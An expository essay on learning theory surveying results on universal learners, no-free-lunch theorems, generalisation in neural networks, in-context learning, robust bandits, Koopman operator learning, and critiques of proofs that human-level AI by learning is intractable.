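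Wolpert had already responded to an earlier argument of this kind by pointing out that a preference for short programs is a particular weighting of the targets, and that the theorems allow some learners to be better than others under a particular weighting. He is correct, but he concedes that the uniform weighting describes real problems badly, which is the point Goldblum and colleagues need.

A more serious difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language of description. artint.info's *Limitations*, a textbook section, gives an example with eight points, each described by three bits x, y and z. One can describe the same points by three other bits:

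- a is 1 if an odd number of x, y and z are 1.
- b is 1 if x and y differ.
- c is 1 if y and z differ.

Suppose each point consists of three bits, x, y and z, and a learner sees four labelled points: 000 is "no", 010 is "yes", 101 is "no" and 111 is "yes". The same points can be described by bits a, b and c, where a is 1 exactly when an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b equals x, and c equals z. A learner that prefers the shortest rule will choose "y is 1" if it uses the first description and "a is 1" if it uses the second. Both rules fit the four labelled points, but they disagree about all four remaining points. Neither description is more basic, because y is also 1 exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are 1.

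Kolmogorov complexity reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That constant matters little for a sequence of a million labels, but with only eight labels it can determine which sequences count as simple.

The argument from simplicity gives good empirical reasons to expect one learner to work on many real problems. It doesn't prove that a universal learner exists, because it relies on the inductive assumption that future data will be as compressible as past data. A learner that favours simplicity may also be unable to find some simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms.

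### One program that learns every computable classifier

Soloveichik's computable PAC learner for all computable ways of labelling strings decides for itself when to stop drawing examples. It works as follows:

1. List all programs h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub>, ..., including those that fail to halt on some inputs.
2. Give program h<sub>i</sub> a test of (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π<sup>2</sup>/6))/ε random examples, rounded up.
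3. Run all the tests in parallel, and output the first program that labels every example in its test correctly.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first program must pass 35 examples, the thousandth 174 and the millionth 312. A program with error above ε passes its test with probability at most 6δ/(π<sup>2</sup>i<sup>2</sup>), and these bounds add up to δ over the whole list. The learner always stops, because some program on the list computes the target. Its hypothesis may run forever on some inputs. These inputs count as errors, so their total probability is at most ε whenever the learner succeeds.

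The number of examples has no useful bound because an early program on the list may be correct but extremely slow. The learner can't determine whether this program will ever halt, so it moves on to later programs, and testing those requires more examples. If an oracle revealed which programs halt on which inputs, the learner could test the programs in order, and the target's place on the list would limit the number of examples.

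To prove that every computable learner for this class has the same defect, Soloveichik constructs a target that contains a simulation of the learner. For each number m, the target sets aside a large block of strings, computes which labelling of the block makes the learner most likely to draw more than m examples, and uses that labelling. Some labelling must make this likely, because a learner that stops after seeing a small part of the block can only guess the rest. So for this one target and any m, there is a distribution under which the learner probably draws more than m examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the probability can be as close to 71 percent as one likes.

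Like Putnam's sequence, this target is built to exploit one particular learner, but it can only delay that learner's success.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

The learners in Soloveichik's theorem need independent random examples. Hanneke (2021), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, drops this assumption and asks for a learner that succeeds under every data process for which success is possible. Hanneke calls such a learner optimistically universal. The target can be any function that meets a mild measurability condition, even an uncomputable one. The learner succeeds if, for every such target, its long-run average error tends to zero as the number of labelled examples grows.

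The answer depends on what the learner sees after its first n labelled examples. An inductive learner fixes its hypothesis at that point. A self-adaptive learner continues to see new examples without labels and can revise its hypothesis. An online learner also finds out each label after predicting it. Three processes on the natural numbers show what is possible:

| Data process | Can a learner succeed on every target? |
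|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | Yes, in all three settings |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, ... | No, because the labels seen so far reveal nothing about later ones |
| 0 once, 1 twice, 2 four times, 3 eight times, and so on | Only online, where memorising the labels limits the mistakes to one for each new number |

Hanneke proves that a process permits inductive learning if and only if it permits self-adaptive learning. The condition for both concerns sequences of sets in which each set contains the next and no point belongs to all of them. A process permits both kinds of learning if and only if, for every such sequence, the expected long-run share of the data in the k-th set tends to zero as k grows. The process 0, 1, 2, 3, ... fails this test because, for every k, all but finitely many of its terms lie in {k, k + 1, ...}.

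For each process that passes, some inductive learner succeeds. On the real line and similar spaces, no single inductive learner succeeds under all of these processes, but a single self-adaptive learner does. It uses a series of increasingly rich classes of hypotheses. For each class, it estimates how often the hypotheses disagree, first from the labelled examples and then from all the data so far. It chooses the richest class for which the two estimates are close, because the labelled examples then represent the later data well enough for that class.

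If this learner fails on some target under a given process, no self-adaptive learner can succeed on every target under that process. Hanneke also proves that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process permits learning, so one has to assume that it does.

Putnam's argument doesn't contradict this result. If we treat each position in Putnam's sequence as an example and each bit as its label, the data process is 0, 1, 2, 3, .... No learner succeeds on every target under this process, so an optimistically universal learner isn't required to. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes or guarantee that the learner can be implemented as a program.

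### Which kinds of universality are possible

Each result rules out one kind of universal learner and leaves a similar kind possible.

| Result | What can't exist | What does exist |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam | A program that eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly | For each n, a program that does so for every sequence of complexity up to n |
| Sterkenburg, on the universal mixture | A predictor at least as good, up to a constant, as every other predictor at its own level of computability | An uncomputable predictor at least as good, up to a constant, as every computable one |
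| Wolpert | A learner whose error on unseen points averages less than one half when all labellings count equally | Learners that do better when some labellings count more than others |
| No free lunch without the uniform weighting | A function of the data alone that does well wherever some other such function does | A method that comes close to the best concept in any class the user supplies, if the class is small enough for the sample |
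| Soloveichik | A program that learns every computable classifier from a number of examples that depends only on the target, ε and δ | A program that learns every computable classifier and determines for itself when to stop |
| Hanneke | On spaces such as the real line, an inductive learner that succeeds under every process that permits inductive learning | A self-adaptive learner that succeeds under every process that permits self-adaptive learning |

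## Kinds of machine learning the classical models leave out

In most of the models so far, the learner knows a restricted concept class, the target stays the same, and the learner's actions don't change the world it is learning about. Much of what people now call machine learning violates at least one of these conditions.

### Networks that can fit anything

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the network's errors on the training data. The network's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can compute under different parameter settings. With suitable parameters, a large network can produce almost any labelling of a realistic training set.

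Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong on about 90 percent of new images, the error rate expected from guessing among ten categories. As the researchers randomised a larger share of the labels, the error on new images rose towards 90 percent.

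With the true labels, the same kinds of network also do well on new images. Classical bounds can't explain this difference. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples, such as the VC bound, is the same for true and random labels. Random labels produce a gap of about 90 percentage points between training error and true error, so the bound must be at least that large, and it guarantees almost nothing when the labels are true.

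*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training isn't limited to a simple part of the class. If it were, the gap between training error and true error would always be small. But on random labels, the training error is close to zero while the true error has to be high. Regularisation, which penalises complicated settings of the parameters, doesn't account for good performance on new data, since networks can do well without it.

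A more careful reply is to consider only the hypotheses that training produces from typical data with true labels. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that uniform convergence can fail even for these. In a simplified version of their example, each input has one informative coordinate, which equals its label (+1 or −1), and a million coordinates of random noise whose squares add up to about 400. The learner's weights are the sum of 100 training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It classifies an input by the sign of the weighted sum of the input's coordinates.

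- On a new input, the informative coordinate contributes 100 in the right direction. The noise typically contributes about 4 in either direction, because random directions in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The learner is almost never wrong.
- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the informative coordinate still contributes 100, but the noise contributes about 400 in the wrong direction. The learner is wrong on all 100 of these.

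Noise of either sign is equally likely, so the reversed inputs are as typical a sample as the originals. For almost any sample, then, the learner could have produced a hypothesis that is wrong on every example in the sample but almost always right elsewhere. Uniform convergence requires that no such hypothesis exist, so it can't explain why this learner succeeds.

### Preferring simple hypotheses without excluding others

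Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory from before the deep learning era is enough to explain these results. A learner can keep a very large class of hypotheses and prefer some to others instead of excluding any, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. One example is fitting a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that is larger for the coefficients of higher powers. The learner then uses higher powers only when the data require them, so it fits a straight line to data that lie on one. In Wilson's tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both the same polynomial without the penalty and a degree-2 polynomial. A degree-150 polynomial with the penalty could also fit pure noise perfectly, as the networks did.

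The corresponding theorem gives every hypothesis h in a countable class a weight P(h), fixed before the data arrive, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of independent examples. If all hypotheses in a finite class have the same weight, this is the familiar counting bound for agnostic learning. Giving more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions turns it into a bound based on compression. For a hypothesis that takes C bits to store, ln(1/P(h)) can be at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

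With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. Fitting 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the square root larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Unlike the VC bound, this one can give different values for true and random labels. It also works for Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because a compressed version of the classifier can drop the million noise weights and still be right.

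The bound is useful for a large network only if the network compresses very well. A million parameters stored at 32 bits each would make the square root about 15. Researchers have nevertheless obtained informative bounds for models with billions of parameters, and Wilson cites several papers that adapt the method to language models. Adapting it meant allowing for words that depend on the words before them and for a loss measure with no upper limit. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues published bounds that become tighter as language models grow, provided the training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

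Wilson is right that a learner can have a large hypothesis class and still perform well on new data, and that theorists have long had the tools to prove it. But the bound can be evaluated only after the network has been trained and compressed, so it can't be used to calculate in advance how many examples are enough, as a PAC bound can. It also doesn't explain why training finds networks that compress well. A complete explanation would have to connect the training procedure to the weights P(h), and the theorem doesn't do this because it holds for any weights and any procedure.

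### Targets that change

In continual learning, the learner must keep adapting because its task or surroundings change. For example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past a spam filter, so both the distribution and the target change. Zhao's *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) ranks learning problems in five levels by the quality of their feedback. The second-lowest level contains problems where the target shifts in response to learning, such as ranking web pages whose owners try to manipulate the ranking.

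Zhao puts adversarial online learning at the same level, but an adversary who only chooses the examples is much less of a problem than one who can also change the target. For the 1,024 initial segments from I<sub>0</sub> to I<sub>1023</sub>, the halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes if the target is fixed. If the target may change up to three times in 1,000 rounds, the algorithm can treat each possible sequence of targets as a single concept. There are fewer than 2<sup>68</sup> such sequences, so it makes at most 67 mistakes. If the target may change in every round, the adversary can declare every prediction wrong.

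A changing target becomes a fixed one if each example includes the round number. But then the examples never repeat, and no learner can succeed on every target when the examples are 0, 1, 2, 3, and so on. So the learner needs some assumption about how the target changes.

Ashwin De Silva and colleagues built such an assumption into their 2024 proposal, prospective learning. The learner outputs a sequence of hypotheses, one for each future time, and success depends on the average error over the future. Suppose the examples are uniform on the numbers from 0 to 9, and the target alternates between I<sub>3</sub> and I<sub>7</sub>. The numbers from 4 to 7 are then labelled "yes" half the time, so any single hypothesis is wrong at least 20 percent of the time in the long run. A prospective learner can output I<sub>3</sub>, I<sub>7</sub>, I<sub>3</sub>, I<sub>7</sub>, ... and make no errors. De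 Silva and colleagues gave conditions under which choosing the sequence that best fits the past leads to the lowest possible future error. The learner still has to know the concept class in advance, though the class now consists of patterns of change.

Other problems have no final answer. In 2023, David Abel and colleagues proposed calling a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. This reverses Gold's criterion, which requires the learner's guesses to eventually stop changing.

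### Learning within a prompt

A language model can improve at a task within a single prompt. If a user gives it several words with their equivalents in an invented code, it may encode the next word correctly, even though its parameters have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A trained network can learn from the examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, because the formal models count any rule from finite data to predictions as a learner. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, is a fixed formula whose predictions improve with more bits of data. The training procedure is a different learner, whose data are the training text and whose hypothesis is the network. A result about the training procedure doesn't automatically apply to the network, or vice versa.

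In 2023, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua gave a PAC treatment of in-context learning. They assumed that the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks and that the model has learned the statistics of this text well. Under mild further assumptions, they proved that a limited number of examples in the prompt is enough for the model to perform any task in the mixture.

To see why, suppose the training text came from 1,000 equally common tasks that label the same inputs in different ways, and that the model predicts exactly as probability theory prescribes. The model then assigns a probability of at least 1/1,000 to any sequence of labels from one of these tasks. By the same argument as for Solomonoff's mixture, it gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, however long the prompt is.

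The examples in the prompt only have to pick out one task from 1,000. Wies and colleagues likewise conclude that the model identifies a task more than it learns one. The training text determines the concept class, so nobody has written that class down, and the guarantee does not cover tasks outside the class.

### Learners that act

A learner that acts influences its own data. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward from that arm only. In the basic version, its regret is the expected reward from always choosing the best arm, minus the reward it received. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. It has to try arms that look poor, because otherwise it might never discover that one of them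 is the best.

Bandit problems allow a learner to recover from any mistake, but in other problems some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other leads to nothing, with no way back. Any learner will go through the wrong door with probability at least one half in one of the two possible worlds, so its regret there over T rounds is at least about T/2. The regret is this high even though the concept class has only two members and one harmless look behind a door would show which door is right. Theorists often avoid the difficulty by assuming that the learner can always recover.

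A learner may also face other learners, or programs that can predict it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why this undermines realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice uses a strategy from the class, Bob may need one from outside it, which would make Alice's assumption about Bob false. Finding a natural, general class that contains its own successful learners is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

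Agnostic learning drops the realizability assumption and compares the learner with the best member of a class. This works well for labelled examples, but Kosoy and Pathak point out that guarantees of this kind are much harder to obtain for learners that act. These guarantees can be impossible when the learner is compared with infinitely many strategies.

### Robust bandits

Robust bandits, which Kosoy introduced in earlier work, weaken realizability in another way. A hypothesis describes only part of the environment. For each arm, it gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set, and makes no claim about which distribution in the set will apply. An adversary picks the true hypothesis at the start, and then each round goes as follows:

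1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The value of an arm is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows. Regret is T times the value of the best arm, minus the learner's total expected reward.

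For example, let each outcome be a point (y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) in a disc of radius 1, let the arms be the numbers x from −0.6 to 0.6, and let the reward be y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>. Suppose the true hypothesis is that y<sub>1</sub> equals x on average, with no restriction on y<sub>2</sub> beyond the disc. In the worst case, the average of y<sub>2</sub> is −√(1 − x<sup>2</sup>), so the best arm is x = 0.6, which guarantees an average reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The learner has to do nearly this well without being told how y<sub>1</sub> depends on x, but it never has to predict y<sub>2</sub>, which could depend on another agent of any complexity.

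Kosoy and Pathak give a fast learner for the case where the arms form a ball, the outcomes form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. (The solutions of these equations also have to stay clear of merely touching the edge of the outcome ball.) The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible. It starts with a small ellipsoid and works in blocks of rounds:

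1. It chooses the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes it considers possible. This is optimistic, because a small set of possible outcomes makes the worst case look better.
2. It plays that arm throughout the block and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log T of them. With blocks of n rounds, a block that leads to an enlargement can add up to about n to the regret, and any other block adds about √n. Ignoring logarithms, the total is about n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T<sup>2/3</sup>, which makes the regret about T<sup>2/3</sup> too. The learner does better if it ends a block as soon as the average strays too far for the number of rounds played. Its regret then grows only as √T, up to logarithms. For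 a million rounds and constants of 1, the regret is 1,000 instead of 10,000. No learner can achieve a lower order than √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T<sup>2/3</sup> to √T, working from the authors' notes.

A fast learner here must run in polynomial time, and its regret must be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T<sup>1−α</sup>, for some fixed α > 0. The second condition is needed because, if the regret only had to grow more slowly than T, a slow learner could count as fast by putting off its long calculations until enough rounds had passed for them to fit within the time limit.

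Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no fast learner exists under standard assumptions about computing time.

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Is there a fast learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear in the arm and the outcome | Yes |
| Simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron and so on) | Ball | Linear | Yes, because only the corners matter |
| General flat-sided solid | Ball | Linear | No |
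| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No |
| Ball | Ball | May multiply the arm by the outcome | No |

In each of the hard cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even if the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which a fast program can find the best arm once it knows the hypothesis, but no fast learner exists.

Robust bandits address the objection that the world may be too complicated for the learner's hypotheses, but they hold the learner to a weaker standard. If the true hypothesis rules out little, its worst case is poor, and a learner can have no regret while earning much less than it could have. The learner's class of hypotheses must still include the true partial description. The model also leaves out irreversible mistakes, because a choice affects later rounds only through what the learner knows. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*,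 Appel and Kosoy extend the approach to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where actions have lasting effects, but they don't address computing time.

### Learning how a system evolves

Scientists often want to learn the long-term behaviour of a system, such as sea ice or a turbulent fluid, from records of how it changes. In a simple model, an unknown function F takes each state x to the next state F(x), and the data are pairs (x, F(x)). The learner outputs a description of the system's behaviour.

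A popular method is to study measurements of the state, called observables, instead of the state itself. If F takes each state to the next, the Koopman operator takes an observable g to the observable whose value at x is g(F(x)), the measurement one step later. This operator is linear even when F is not. For example, if F(x) = x<sup>2</sup> on the positive numbers, the observable ln x doubles at every step, so 2 is an eigenvalue of the operator. The operator's spectrum, which generalises the set of eigenvalues, contains information about the system's cycles, stability and chaos.

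The usual way to estimate the Koopman operator is to choose N observables and fit a matrix to M pairs of states. Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025), in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*, stress that M has to go to infinity before N does. If N is larger than M, many matrices fit the data equally well. In general, one can't combine the two limits into one. Their order matters even for a formula as simple as M/(M + N), which tends to 1 if M goes to infinity first and to 0 if N does.

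*Computing Spectra* (2015) measures how hard a problem is by its Solvability Complexity Index, the smallest number of successive limits with which any method can reach the right answer. Identification in the limit uses one limit. The running example C (the initial segments and N) needs exactly two. No learner identifies C from text in one limit, but a learner with a threshold t can do it in two. It guesses N if the largest number seen so far is at least t, and otherwise guesses the segment up to that number. For every t, its guesses eventually settle, and as t increases, the settled guesses converge to the target.

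The second limit makes the answer harder to use. At any fixed threshold, the learner may converge to N when the target is a long segment. Raising the threshold along with the number of examples doesn't help, because on the text 0, 1, 2, 3, ... a learner that sets t = n after n examples always guesses a segment, even though the target is N.

Boullé, Colbrook and Conradie (2025), in *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, classify several problems in this way. They choose a space in which observables that are close together have similar values at every point, and this usually reduces the number of limits needed by one. The problems concern the Koopman operator and its counterpart, the Perron–Frobenius operator, which moves states forward. For each operator, the task is to compute either the approximate point spectrum (the factors by which some observable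 is very nearly multiplied at each step) or a looser version that allows a fixed error ε.

| What the method must find | Limits needed in general |
|---|---|
| Factors for the Perron–Frobenius operator, to within ε | 1 |
| Exact factors for the Perron–Frobenius operator | 2 |
| Factors for the Koopman operator, to within ε | 2 |
| Exact factors for the Koopman operator | 3 |

The Koopman operator is harder because the data show where each state leads but never provide a complete list of the states that lead to it. The proof that one limit is not enough uses an adversary much like Gold's. Number the states 1, 2, 3, ... and compare two kinds of system:

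- If every state leads to the next one forever, no state leads to state 1. The observable that is 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere becomes zero after one step, so 0 belongs to the spectrum.
- If the states form finite cycles, the operator only rearranges the values of an observable. Every factor then has absolute value 1, and the looser version allows only values within ε of that.

The adversary shows each state leading to the next until the method outputs a value close to 0, which it must eventually do because the system might continue that way forever. By then the method has looked at only finitely many states, so the adversary closes them into a cycle and starts again with the remaining states. The resulting system consists entirely of cycles, but the method outputs a value close to 0 infinitely often and never converges.

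The method receives exact data, so this argument doesn't depend on noise. Boullé and colleagues also prove that randomised methods can't avoid the extra limits, since none can be guaranteed to succeed with probability above 2/3. Like Gold's theorem, these results concern the worst system in a broad class, and a narrower class may need fewer limits.

For the first row of the table, a program can check that each factor it reports is correct to within ε, although it can't determine how many it has missed. Gold's learners usually have no such check. Boullé and colleagues applied the check to the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, using 10,000 states from 500 short simulations. A widely used method reported many eigenvalues inside the unit circle, and the check showed that most of them were spurious.

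Some systems can't be learned however many limits the learner takes, because different laws produce the same data. If a system conserves energy and the recorded trajectory has energy 1, multiplying the law of motion by the energy gives a different law that fits the trajectory equally well. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) shows that this ambiguity can occur in non-chaotic systems, including a version of the Lorenz equations, whereas the chaotic Lorenz system's behaviour determines its equations uniquely. Although chaos makes long-range prediction harder, here it makes the law easier to identify, because a chaotic trajectory covers enough of the system's possible states to rule out the alternatives.

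## What an impossibility proof about perfect learners would need

People who hear of these theorems often sum them up as "no perfect learner can exist". That sentence has no truth value until someone specifies five things:

1. what counts as perfect
2. which learners it covers (all functions from data to hypotheses, all programs, or all fast programs)
3. which targets and sources of data count
4. whether the hard case may depend on the learner
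5. which unproved assumptions the proof may use

### How each choice changes the answer

Suppose a learner predicts each bit of a computable sequence before seeing it, and is perfect if it makes only finitely many mistakes on every such sequence. By Putnam's argument, no program is perfect, although some uncomputable functions are. Harrington's program is perfect under a weaker criterion, where the learner outputs hypotheses about the whole sequence and each hypothesis after some point may be wrong at finitely many positions. If the targets are limited to sequences of complexity at most n, some program is perfect even under the original criterion.

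Putnam builds a different sequence for each predictor. No single computable sequence defeats every program, because a program that prints the sequence also predicts it. A sequence of coin tosses can defeat every program, but nobody expects a learner to predict coin tosses. Any one program has probability zero of making only finitely many mistakes on the tosses, and there are only countably many programs, so almost every sequence of tosses defeats them all.

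Impossibility proofs rely on unproved assumptions when the learner must be fast. Suppose the targets are sequences that some program prints within an agreed time limit for each bit. A fast predictor can add one program to its list at each step and always follow the first one that fits the data. It makes finitely many mistakes on every target, but if the right program is 100 bits long, around 2<sup>100</sup> wrong ones may come before it. A majority vote over all the programs would make only about 100 mistakes, but it would take far too long. If secure ciphers exist, which nobody has proved, no predictor can be both fast and nearly this accurate, because a cipher turns a short secret key into a long sequence that no fast program can predict.

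### The step that is usually missing

An impossibility theorem about a formal class of learners supports the corresponding informal claim only if the class contains everything people call learning. The Church-Turing thesis gives reason to think that "all programs" contains every method a person could write down and follow. "All functions from finite data to hypotheses" is broader still. But even this class leaves out some kinds of learning, because it fixes what the learner receives. Angluin's L* learns regular languages by asking questions, so a proof about learners that can only receive data doesn't apply to it.

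Physics has a well-known example of an impossibility proof that assumed too much. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no hidden variables (unobserved properties that would determine the results of measurements) could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his formal assumptions was equivalent to the conclusion. In *No-go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher of science Radin Dardashti argues that scientists have often drawn lessons from impossibility theorems that the theorems don't support. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) also warns of implicit assumptions.

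Informal arguments can also be unclear about which kind of impossibility they assert. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy sorts claims that language models can't produce human-level language into five types. The task might be uncomputable, computable but too slow, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computation at all. Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world sounds like a claim about representation, but Guerzhoy classifies it as a claim about learning because a large enough network could represent such a model. Guerzhoy finds that many of the other arguments are also about learning, and that even those that can be stated precisely are far from being proved.

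### Three tests

One test of an impossibility proof is to change the model or the success criterion and see whether the result still holds. In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*, Scott Aaronson warns that people who know only one formalism easily mistake it for the truth, and he recommends learning others.

Another check is to apply the argument to people and to systems that already work. If it rules them out too, something is wrong with it. Proofs that a problem is hard for computers, for example, cover any step-by-step method, including one that a person carries out, so they don't give people an advantage. This undermines Nathan Myhrvold's argument, quoted by the essayist Gwern, that people who work on the boundary of such problems need never fear a lack of work because some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers.

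Finally, the proof would need to account for inductive bias. Even if every learner fails on some target in a broad class, a learner with a suitable bias may succeed on all the targets anyone cares about.

| Theorem | Does it survive a change of model or criterion? | Does it rule out people or working systems? | Could a learner with a suitable bias still succeed where it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
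| Gold: no learner identifies from text a class with every finite language and an infinite one | No, because labelled examples make every countable class identifiable | Only if children would have to succeed on every possible text | Yes, if the languages that matter form a narrower class |
| Putnam: no program learns to predict every computable sequence | Partly, because it also covers randomised programs but fails under Harrington's criterion | Only on a sequence built to defeat that person or system | Yes, on every sequence up to a chosen complexity |
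| Wolpert: every learner's error on unseen points averages one half | No, because it needs equal weights for all labellings | Yes, if one takes equal weights to describe the real world | Yes, if the real targets favour some labellings |

All three theorems are correct, but none shows that a learner must fail on the targets that matter in practice. A more recent argument is meant to show that it must.

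### The AI-by-Learning problem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. The paper grants that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a human. It disputes the claim that machine learning will inevitably find such a program soon.

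The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost. Her data are free of errors and sampling bias. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a human might do in it, described in m bits. Let B be the set of all strings of m bits, and let B<sub>s</sub> contain the behaviours that humans might display in situation s.

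Dr. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D and receives a limit K on the size of her program. With probability at least δ(n), she must find a program A of at most K bits such that

P(A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>) ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random is suitable. The functions δ(n) and ε(n) need only be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d once n is large enough. If d is 2 and n is 1,000, Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only one time in a million, and her program needs to beat chance by only one in a million. Van Rooij and colleagues make the task this easy on purpose, reasoning that if even the easy version is intractable, the real problem must be at least as hard.

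### The Ingenia theorem

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit k and a way to draw labelled strings (x, y), where x has n bits and y is 0 or 1. One of two cases holds, and the task is to determine which:

- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label.
- Chance: every program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−c</sup></sup>, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

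Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast program for doing this would give a fast randomised program for every problem in NP.

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

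1. Treat each string x as a situation and its label as the behaviour, set K = k, and run the method.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if this program does clearly better than one half, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case a suitable program exists, so each run has probability at least δ(n) of finding one that beats chance by ε(n). In the chance case no program of the permitted size is right noticeably more than half the time. For example, if δ(n) and ε(n) are both 0.01, 460 runs leave less than a 1 percent chance that every run fails. About 215,000 fresh examples per run are enough to distinguish a success rate of 51 percent from one of 50 percent. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

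The theorem assumes that fast randomised programs can't solve every problem in NP, which is widely believed but unproved. Van Rooij and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions from the theorem than its formal statement. They argue that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard of the AI-by-Learning problem and are wrong in exponentially many situations. They say any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which resembles human cognition only in tests that aren't rigorous. They extend this to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because they regard these as already domain-general and able to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help. Even if engineers could model each piece tractably, they couldn't combine the pieces tractably, since that would make the whole problem tractable.

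### Whose behaviour is hard to learn?

The main objection, which Guerzhoy (2024) raises in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the proof runs the learning method on data that have no connection with people. The distribution D stands for human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but the data in the proof come from Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could work on human data and fail on those, so the proof rules out only a method that works for every distribution that a fast program can sample. It was already well known from Valiant's work in 1984 that, under cryptographic assumptions, no fast learner can do this.

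Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. The same argument would then "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify these images, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also "prove" that no fast method can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

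It is a mistake to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst case is. Deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, but many formulas are easy, including all those made of two-condition "or" clauses joined by "and". Human behaviour could likewise be easy to learn. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, while most distributions the proof allows have no such structure.

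According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has responded that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample, not completely arbitrary ones. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a fast program can produce examples labelled by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. To repair the proof, one would have to turn each hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance into data that people might actually produce.

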